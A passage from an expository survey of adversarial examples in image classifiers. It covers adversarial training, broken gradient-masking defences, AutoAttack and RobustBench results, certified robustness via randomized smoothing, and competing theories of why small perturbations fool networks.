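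The update may not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem shows that it does for smooth functions if the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly here, so Mądry and colleagues rely on the observation that the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

How well adversarial training works depends on the strength of the attack used in training and the size of the network. Networks trained on single gradient-sign steps at large perturbation budgets learned to handle the narrow set of images that this method produces, but had no resistance to projected gradient descent. Small MNIST networks trained against projected gradient descent predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training made them accurate.

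On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' large network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 50.0% against the seven-step search and 45.8% against a twenty-step one. Images made to fool an undefended copy of the network lowered its accuracy only to 86.0%. On MNIST, where the budget was 0.3, robust accuracy was 89.3% against their strongest search. These were the best results of 2017, but they called the CIFAR-10 figure "still far from satisfactory".

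### Defences that hid the gradient

Papers on other defences soon reported higher numbers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker who knows the network and the defence, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits on perturbation size set in the original papers.

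A simple example is a defence that rounds every pixel value to a multiple of 32 before classifying the image. Values of 103 and 104 both become 96. A tiny change usually disappears after rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient-based search has no direction to follow. The network behind the rounding is as fragile as before, and a change that pushes enough pixels over a rounding threshold still fools it.

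Athalye and colleagues got around this by running the image through the real defence but computing the gradient as if the rounding step had not changed the image. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but following it over many steps still leads to an adversarial example. Against defences that use random operations, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, because the gradient from a single draw points in a misleading direction. Some defences first run the image through a long repair process that makes gradients vanish or explode. For these, they either approximated the repair process or rewrote the problem in variables that avoid it.

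| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under attack, original paper | Accuracy under attack, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Cleaning the image, for instance by rebuilding it from patches of clean images | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
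| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to repair the image | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

These figures are for changes of about 8 grey levels, except for the image-cleaning defence, which used an $\ell_2$ budget. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone, because the encoding interfered with the search for adversarial changes during training.

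The original papers often contained hints of the problem. Images made to fool a different network lowered the accuracy of the thermometer defence to 67%, while a direct attack with full knowledge of the network left it at 80%. An attacker with more knowledge should do at least as well, so the direct attack must have missed images that would have fooled the network. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step one, or an attack that doesn't reach 100% success even when it can change the image by any amount.

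They could not refute the claims of the two remaining defences, both of which used adversarial training. Their own attack left Mądry and colleagues' network with 47% accuracy. A better attack may still exist, and one would be enough to refute either defence. To prove that a defence holds, its designer has to rule out every attack, including those nobody has invented yet.

### A common test

Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill and time, and the people who propose a defence have little incentive to break it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a test that anyone can run without tuning. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail.

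Two of the searches are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their step size automatically. They start with steps of twice the budget to explore widely. At set checkpoints, they halve the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, and restart from the image with the highest loss so far. A third search, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves the image across a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. It doesn't use the gradient, so hiding the gradient does not stop it.

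One of the two gradient searches also uses a new loss. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes no prediction, but it can reduce the gradient of the standard loss to zero, as happened with defensive distillation. Croce and Hein's loss divides this effect out. For a correctly classified image whose three highest logits are $a$, $b$ and $c$, in descending order, it equals

$$-\frac{a-b}{a-c}$$

For logits of 9, 4 and 1, the loss is $-5/8$. Multiplying all three by 100 leaves the loss unchanged, so it guides the search in the same way.

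Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than ten percentage points lower. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences but don't claim that it finds every weakness.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a leaderboard, *RobustBench*, around the test. It is restricted to classifiers with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop at prediction time, which excludes the main ways of hiding gradients that Athalye and colleagues had found. By late 2020, it listed Mądry and colleagues' network at 44.04%, less than two percentage points below the figure they reported in 2017. Two defences published in 2019 and 2020, after the warning about hidden gradients, scored 0.28% and 0.26%.

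### The current leaders

In April 2026 the top entry on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8 grey levels, was a 2024 network by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues. It correctly classifies 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of attacked ones. For about one image in five, then, a change that most people would barely notice makes the network's correct answer wrong.

The second entry, MeanSparse, shows why a fixed test isn't enough, because its apparent gain seems to have come from the test. It takes Bartoldson and colleagues' network and adds an operation that removes small variations in the network's internal features. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%, which would put it first. When attackers skipped the added operation in the gradient calculation, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the network without the addition. The same happened on CIFAR-100, a similar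 dataset with 100 classes. RobustBench lists MeanSparse there at 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under stronger attacks, against 42.66% for the best entry.

On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4 grey levels, the leading model in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is a MeanSparse version of Swin-L, a large transformer, with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. The robust figure comes from AutoAttack alone, so it is best read as an upper limit. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.7% and 62.3% for an adversarially trained Swin-L without MeanSparse, but on only 1,000 images. Sampling error on so few images is about three points either way, so the two results can't show whether MeanSparse helps.

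These scores also do not extend to changes outside the budget. Athalye and colleagues noted that adversarial training against $\ell_\infty$ changes gives only limited protection under other distance measures. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey by an independent researcher, cites an evaluation of 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack for each model, accuracy was below that of random guessing.

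### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on defences usually compare a new model with earlier defended ones, so readers rarely see how much the defence reduces clean accuracy. Bunzel calculated this reduction for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The last column below compares each model's clean accuracy with that of an undefended model of the same or a similar architecture.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean difference from undefended model |
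|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

The ImageNet comparison is the cleanest, because Bunzel found an exact architectural match for every model. On the other datasets, many matches are approximate. When Bunzel kept only the exact matches for CIFAR-100, the difference shrank from 17.5 to 14.0 points. The undefended accuracies also come from published papers and model collections, which used different training recipes. For some ImageNet architectures, Bunzel deliberately used results from the original recipe instead of a later, improved one, so the true difference on ImageNet may be larger than 8.5 points.

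The means include old models, and newer ones do better. Defended ImageNet models published in 2019 have a mean clean accuracy of 62.6%, compared with 77.4% for those from 2024. RobustBench has no models newer than 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about more recent work.

Someone choosing a classifier needs both numbers. If nobody is likely to attack it, the defended model's extra 8.5 errors per hundred images are a strong reason to choose an undefended one. The defended model is the better choice if an attacker can make changes of 4 grey levels, because an undefended model will then get almost everything wrong.

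### Guarantees from random noise

AutoAttack can show only that known searches failed. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), offered a guarantee against every change up to a given size. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel value in many copies of an image, run an ordinary classifier on each copy and return the most common answer. The classifier has usually been trained on noisy images so that it can classify them accurately.

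This voting procedure is stable because shifting the image slightly shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the two clouds overlap heavily. Suppose the top class wins with probability $p_A$. After a change of $\ell_2$ length $r$, the worst possible classifier would still give that class a probability of at least

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. As long as this stays above one half, the class keeps its majority. The guaranteed radius is therefore

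$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

The radius can be slightly larger when the remaining votes are split among several classes. With noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, pixel values from 0 to 1, and a top class that wins at least 99% of the votes, the radius is about 1.16, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33. At worst, a change of length 0.5 would lower the top class's share to 91%, and a change of length 1.16 would lower it to 50%.

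Nobody knows $p_A$ exactly, so the program estimates a lower limit from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the radius can't exceed about 1.9 at this noise level. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers accuracy.

The certificate guarantees that the predicted class won't change, but that class may already be wrong. It applies to the voting procedure, not to the underlying classifier used alone. It doesn't cover changes larger than the radius, and turning a picture slightly or putting a sticker on it can easily exceed that limit.

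The radius is also small when converted into an $\ell_\infty$ budget. An ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an $\ell_2$ length of 1.16 spread equally over them changes each by less than one grey level. Changing every value by 4 levels, as RobustBench allows, gives a length of about 6.1. Cohen and colleagues' own ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, which can't be compared directly with the 62% on the leaderboard because the budgets differ so much.

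### More data and larger networks

Sven Gowal and colleagues, in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), trained the same large architecture on CIFAR-10 with and without extra images. The extra images raised clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1% and robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9%, so a lack of data had limited both.

Bartoldson and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), took this much further. Their leading network used 300 million synthetic images made by a generative model, 6,000 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. They also trained networks of many sizes on data of varying amount and quality, and fitted curves that predict robust accuracy from these three factors. The curves showed that earlier record-holders had used computing power inefficiently, and predicted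 that robust accuracy would rise slowly and level off near 90%, partly because some attacked images no longer clearly show their original class.

A forecast like this extends a curve well beyond the data, and a new training method could change its shape. But it suggests that scaling up current training methods won't bring robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 close to 100%. The gain from 65.9% in 2020 to 73.7% in 2024 already needed hundreds of millions of images.

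Robust accuracy on ImageNet has had more room to improve. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) describes a very large vision transformer trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of over a billion web images. The model raised the record for $\ell_\infty$ robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.4 points, from about 59.6% to about 71%. This is well above the best of the 30 ImageNet models in VanillaBench, almost all of which used no extra training data.

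### Whether the cost is inherent

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some loss of ordinary accuracy is unavoidable. They used an artificial problem with two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Many weak features, say 10,000, are each a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label.

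Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their average gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 moves all the means to the other side of zero, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 can't turn $+1$ into $-1$. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can combine near-perfect ordinary accuracy with high robust accuracy. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and a classifier's ordinary error is at most $\delta$, its robust accuracy is at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can't exceed 19% robust accuracy.

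The proof is sound, but photographs may not resemble the problem it describes. In that problem, the attacker makes the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other, so even a perfect classifier couldn't use them. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues checked for such overlap in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness* (2020). The closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels were about 54 grey levels apart in $\ell_\infty$ distance, far more than the 16 levels an attacker could close by changing each image by 8. A classifier could therefore in principle be both accurate and robust on these images, though a network may not be able to learn it from 50,000 examples.

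In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), Tianyu Pang and colleagues blamed the conflict between accuracy and robustness on how robustness is defined. The usual objective requires the same prediction everywhere within the budget. Suppose 70% of people would call a smudged digit a 4, but only 60% would after a slight change. A model that predicted both percentages correctly would still count as partly wrong, because the objective requires 70% in both cases. Pang and colleagues instead compare the prediction for the altered image with the true probabilities for that image. The ideal model then has no error, so the definition no longer puts accuracy and robustness in conflict. This doesn't show that training can reach the ideal, and the new definition matters less for clear photographs, where the true probabilities barely change.

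In practice, defended classifiers still usually lose clean accuracy. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods across 229 models and seven datasets, and found that adversarial training improved accuracy under both worst-case and random changes but lowered clean accuracy. Methods aimed only at random changes kept more clean accuracy but were weaker against worst-case changes. Bunzel found only two defended models that beat their undefended counterparts on clean accuracy, one on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_2$ budget, both by about 0.4 points.

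Extra data improves both scores, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed trade-off between them. It fits better with the view that much of the current loss in accuracy comes from limited data and imperfect training. Still, no CIFAR-10 model defended against changes of 8 grey levels has matched an undefended network of exactly the same architecture. In Bunzel's comparison, the closest was 2.2 points behind.

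## Why tiny perturbations work

Researchers still disagree about why such small changes make accurate classifiers fail. Some blame the nearly linear arithmetic inside neural networks, and others blame the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Others think that training sets are too small, or that photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label. These explanations overlap, and none accounts for every experiment.

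### Many small pushes in one direction

In the paper that introduced the gradient-sign step, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that tiny perturbations work because of linearity. Suppose an image has $n$ pixel values and a linear classifier's weights have average size $m$. An attacker who moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, because the effects add up. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift is only $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$.

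The worst pattern of signs therefore moves the score $\sqrt{n}$ times as far as a random one. That factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

Designers keep neural networks close to linear because nearly linear networks are easier to train. The most common activation function, ReLU, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten 4 further along the gradient-sign direction, the network's scores changed in nearly straight segments, and it gave wrong answers over long unbroken stretches. This counts against the earlier suggestion that adversarial examples are scattered among ordinary images like rational numbers among the reals.

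Linearity could also explain transfer, since networks trained on the same task may all resemble the same linear classifier. When a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs near a stored pattern, agreed with the maxout network on 54.3% of their shared errors. The RBF network was also less confident in its errors. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ it misclassified 55.4% of the digits with an average confidence of 1.2%, while the linear classifier misclassified 99.9% with an average confidence of 79.3%. But the RBF network was much less accurate to begin with, and the deeper versions that Goodfellow and colleagues tried were hard to train.

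The $\sqrt{n}$ argument explains the difference between worst-case and random changes better than it explains why the harmful change is so small. The four-pixel classifier from earlier shows this. It gave an image a score of 0.5, and any $\varepsilon$ above 0.0625 could flip the prediction. Suppose we repeat every pixel 100 times, as if the picture had a higher resolution, and multiply the classifier's constant by 100. The score rises to 50, but the largest shift an attacker can cause also grows 100-fold, so the prediction still flips at 0.0625. Random changes of 0.1 per pixel used to shift the score by about 0.42, nearly enough to flip the prediction. They now shift it by about 4.2, far less than the 50 needed. The extra dimensions made random noise less harmful without making the worst case any worse.

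### Boundaries that lean

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, called the formal argument for linearity unconvincing. They described classes of images on which linear classifiers are not vulnerable to tiny perturbations. They also observed that the perturbations that fool a linear classifier of 3s and 7s look very different from those that fool a large ImageNet network.

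Their own explanation is that real images fill only a thin sheet of the space of possible images, and a boundary can cross the sheet in the right place but tilt so far that it passes close to most of the images. Suppose each image is a pair of numbers, where the first is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the class and the second is always within 0.001 of zero. The rule "first number above zero" classifies every image correctly, and an attacker needs a change of length 1 to reach its boundary. The rule "first number plus 50 times the second above zero" is just as accurate, because the extra term never exceeds 0.05 in size. But a change of length about 0.02, almost entirely in the second number, is enough to cross its boundary.

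Tanay and Griffin found that strong regularisation, which keeps weights small, moves a linear classifier towards choosing the nearest class average and makes adversarial examples weak. With very little regularisation, the classifier overfits by tilting its boundary, which makes adversarial examples strong. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, conjectured that adversarial training works by removing this tilt. If so, an attacker then has to move an image along the sheet on which the images lie, towards pictures that look different.

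Tilting can't fully explain adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out that David Stutz and colleagues found some that lie on the sheet of realistic images itself, and these don't depend on the boundary tilting into the empty space around it.

### Errors on high-dimensional spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a problem in which every possible input is known. Each input is a point on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere it is on. They trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new test points.

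A gradient search still found errors. It moved points only along their own sphere, so every altered point remained a valid input with the same label. On the inner sphere, the average distance to an error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that a small error rate forces errors to lie near most points of such a sphere, whatever the classifier. Choose any direction as "north". In high dimensions almost the whole surface lies close to the equator, because a random point's height is typically only about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The way to keep errors as far as possible from everything else is to gather them in a cap around the pole, but a cap that holds even 1% of the surface reaches nearly to the equator. For a classifier with accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere, the average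 distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10 at 99% accuracy. At an error rate of one in ten million it is about 0.23, so the network's 0.18 was not far below it. Networks of three different designs also came close to the limit.

The proof depends on the shape of the sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues showed that handwritten digits don't behave this way. They constructed a set that contains 1% of MNIST digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so its error rate didn't force its errors to be that close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also cautions that real data may resemble a structured sheet more than a uniform sphere.

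Even on the spheres, the learner may be part of the cause. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network that squares its inputs and can represent the perfect answer. It learned that answer when trained on unlimited data. When it was trained on one million examples, 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the range that guarantees no errors, although its estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$. When they started it at a perfect solution, further training lowered the average loss but produced adversarial examples within 1,000 steps.

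### From errors in noise to the nearest boundary

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied the geometry to a setting closer to real images. They asked how close the nearest error should be to an image, given how often a classifier fails under random noise. This distance can be calculated exactly if the decision boundary is flat.

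Suppose the boundary is at distance $d$ from an image, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$. The noisy image is misclassified when that number exceeds $d$, which happens with probability $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$. Solving for the distance gives

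$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With an error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about $-2.33$, so the boundary is 0.23 away. This distance doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but the length of the noise does, because noise in all $n$ values adds up to about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.5 from the original, and a typical noisy 224 by 224 colour image is about 39 away. A classifier that gets 99% of images right at a distance of 39 therefore has an error about 170 times closer to the original than the typical noisy image is.

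The formula also fits the digit networks that Szegedy and colleagues attacked. The nearest errors they found were about 1.6 away, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no mistakes. The noise would need to be sixteen standard deviations from its mean to cross a flat boundary at that distance.

Network boundaries are curved, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image they found the noise level that caused 1% errors, then searched for the closest error with projected gradient descent. Most of the distances they found were near the flat-boundary prediction. In one ImageNet example, noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ caused a picture of a panda to be labeled "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found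 "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, so a prediction from one wrong class can badly overstate the distance to the nearest error.

For noisy images, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how tightly Gaussian noise is concentrated, gives a bound that doesn't assume a flat boundary. If a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of a picture are errors, with $\mu$ below one half, at least half of all the copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A flat boundary is the best possible case. The bound applies only to the noisy copies, not to the clean picture they came from.

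The formula takes errors in noise as given, so it doesn't explain why networks make them. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise of $\sigma = 0.15$, and it reached 99.9% accuracy on the noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. The link between errors in noise and vulnerability to small worst-case changes also didn't hold for Mądry and colleagues' defended MNIST network, which resisted such changes but was no better in Gaussian noise. Its boundary is far from flat, and Ford and colleagues treat it as a special case.

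### Too few examples

The drop from 99.9% to 77.5% looks like ordinary overfitting, and adversarial training shows a similar pattern. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network that withstood attacks on nearly all of its training images. On test images, it classified about 87% correctly without an attack but only 47% under attack. The researchers suspected that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are enough to learn ordinary classification but too few for robust classification.

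They proved that such a difference exists in a simple Gaussian model. A label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and the example is a list of $d$ numbers drawn from

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is a hidden pattern whose entries have a typical size of 1, and $\sigma$ is the noise in each number. Schmidt and colleagues let $\sigma$ grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$. One labelled example is then enough for a linear classifier with at most 1% error. For robustness to changes of $\varepsilon$ per number, any learning method whatsoever stays near 50% error, no better than guessing, if the number of examples is at most

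$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

where $c$ is a fixed constant. About $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, times another constant, are enough to succeed as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most one quarter.

A concrete case shows why the extra examples are needed. Let $d = 10{,}000$ and $\sigma = 5$, and let each entry of the hidden pattern be $+1$ or $-1$. A learner with one example uses it as its weights. The pattern contributes about 10,000 to the score of a new example, while the noise in the score has a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the prediction is almost always right. But the weights are mostly noise, and their average absolute value is 4.1. An attacker who changes each entry of the new example by 0.25 can therefore shift the score by $0.25 \times 4.1 \times 10{,}000$, or about 10,200. This cancels the pattern's contribution, and accuracy falls to roughly half.

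If the learner averages four examples, much of the noise cancels and the average weight shrinks to 2.2. The same attack now removes about 5,400, and the classifier is right more than 99% of the time under attack. Noise in the weights does little harm on ordinary examples because it is as likely to help as to hurt, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that makes all of it hurt.

The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed a problem where every input number is $+1$ or $-1$. One example is enough for robustness to any $\varepsilon$ below 1, because the classifier can round each number back to $+1$ or $-1$ before using it. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a rounding layer reduced the number of training images needed for robustness, but it made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

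The data explanation fits defended networks best. Gowal and colleagues found that extra images raised their robust accuracy. It is less convincing for undefended networks. In the Gaussian model, plain averaging becomes robust with enough examples, but ordinary training on over a million ImageNet images still produces networks that fail after changes of one grey level. More data may also not be enough for some problems. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes learning problems where a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient to identify it, but no algorithm in a broad class can find it efficiently.

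### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

A network trained only for accuracy has no reason to prefer patterns that people can see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that photographs contain many faint patterns that genuinely predict the label and that a small change can reverse. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

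$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image, and non-robust otherwise. The 10,000 weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem from the previous section were useful but non-robust.

To test whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that look mislabeled to a person. They chose a new class for each training image, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They altered the image very slightly until an ordinary network assigned it that class, then stored it with the new label. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on the original test images with the correct labels.

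The second network did much better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% expected from guessing, so it learned something useful from the alterations. This suggests that they were not meaningless quirks of the first network. The experiment also used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
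|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label fixed by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence, because every dog in its training set was labeled "cat", every cat was labeled as another fixed class, and so on. The visible shape of a dog therefore predicted the label "cat" perfectly during training, and a network that relied on it would call every dog in the test set a cat. The network could reach 43.7% only by learning the faint patterns that the alterations had added.

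In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile patterns. They adjusted unrelated images until an adversarially trained network's internal features for them matched its features for the original training images. A new network trained normally on the adjusted images was accurate and fairly robust. When they used an undefended network to make the images instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

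The theory would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks that learn the same fragile patterns will fail on the same changes. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. Designs that learned more from these pictures were also more easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network.

Several researchers replied to Ilyas and colleagues in the online journal *Distill* in 2019. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them learned nothing that helped it classify normal images. Some adversarial examples are therefore quirks of one network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that fragile features are one cause of adversarial examples.

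Gabriel Goh asked whether the alterations had also added a little visible evidence for the new label. He found that this could explain a small part of the accuracy when the labels were random. It can't explain the 43.7%, because the visible features in that training set pointed to the wrong answer. Goh also showed that the formal definition of a "useful, non-robust" feature is too loose, because a robust feature mixed with useless noise meets it. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but replied that networks trained on such mixtures would not have done well on the test images.

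Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, questioned whether these patterns are invisible to people. For each image, they computed perturbations on 270 networks, using ten noisy copies of the image per network, and averaged all 2,700. With the sign reversed and the contrast raised, the average often showed the outline of the original object. Twelve people identified the class from 20 options with 80.7% accuracy, excluding the best and worst score in each group. The averaged perturbation also lowered the average accuracy of four other networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, whereas a perturbation from a single network lowered it only to 63.3%.

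Much of what these perturbations share across networks thus seems to be a faint negative of the object that partly erases the object. This fits the idea that perturbations attack useful features, but not the claim that people can't understand any of these features. But averaging keeps only what many networks have in common, so it can't show what else each perturbation contains.

More recent papers propose other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* argues that the set of images a network assigns to a class has far too many dimensions. Its main evidence that fragile features aren't the only cause is that robust networks compress this whole set rather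 than just ignoring particular features.

### A theorem about random convolutional networks

Most image classifiers in these experiments are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that for most random draws of the weights, such networks have adversarial examples close to their inputs even before training. For a fixed input with values between $-1$ and $1$, one gradient step of bounded length changes the network's answer between two classes with a probability of at least 95% over those draws.

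The bound on the step doesn't grow with the number of input values $N$. If most of these values are not close to zero, the input's length grows like $\sqrt{N}$, so the harmful change is only about a constant times $1/\sqrt{N}$ of that length. For 150,528 values, $1/\sqrt{N}$ is about 0.26%. The constant depends on the number of layers and the activation function and may be large, so the theorem gives no usable distance for a particular network.

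The proof combines three facts that hold with high probability. The network's output is at most some constant $a$ in size, the length of its gradient is at least some constant $C$, and within a distance of $2a/C$ the gradient changes by no more than $C/3$. Following the gradient for that distance changes the output by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C}\times\frac{2C}{3}=\frac{4a}{3}$$

This is more than $a$, so the output crosses zero and the answer flips. A single larger step also works, but that is harder to prove.

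The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, limits on how the layers' widths change, and a smooth activation function. This excludes standard ReLU, which has a sharp corner, though Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar result to hold for it. The most important assumption is that the weights are random. An untrained network's answers are arbitrary, so a flipped answer isn't a mistake in any useful sense, and the theorem doesn't cover how training changes the boundary. It does show that a nearly constant gradient is enough to make the answer fragile, even without data or learned features.

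### Which explanations can be true together

The linearity account, the noise formula and the convolutional theorem all describe a boundary that is nearly flat close to an image, but they don't explain why the boundary lies where it does. Fragile features or scarce data could explain its position, and either could be true alongside linearity. A network could learn some weights from faint but real patterns and others from noise in a limited training set.

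The stronger claim that a classifier's error rate forces its errors to be close is harder to defend for real images. The MNIST construction contradicts it for digits. Results on CIFAR-10 are also evidence against it, because defended networks make more mistakes on clean images than undefended ones, yet their nearest errors are further away.

Experiments on image size could help separate the effect of the networks' linearity from that of the data's geometry. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that adversarial examples become easier to make as the number of input values grows. It leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. Enlarging the same pictures would add input values without changing the content. Comparing more and less linear networks at the same image size would test the effect of design.

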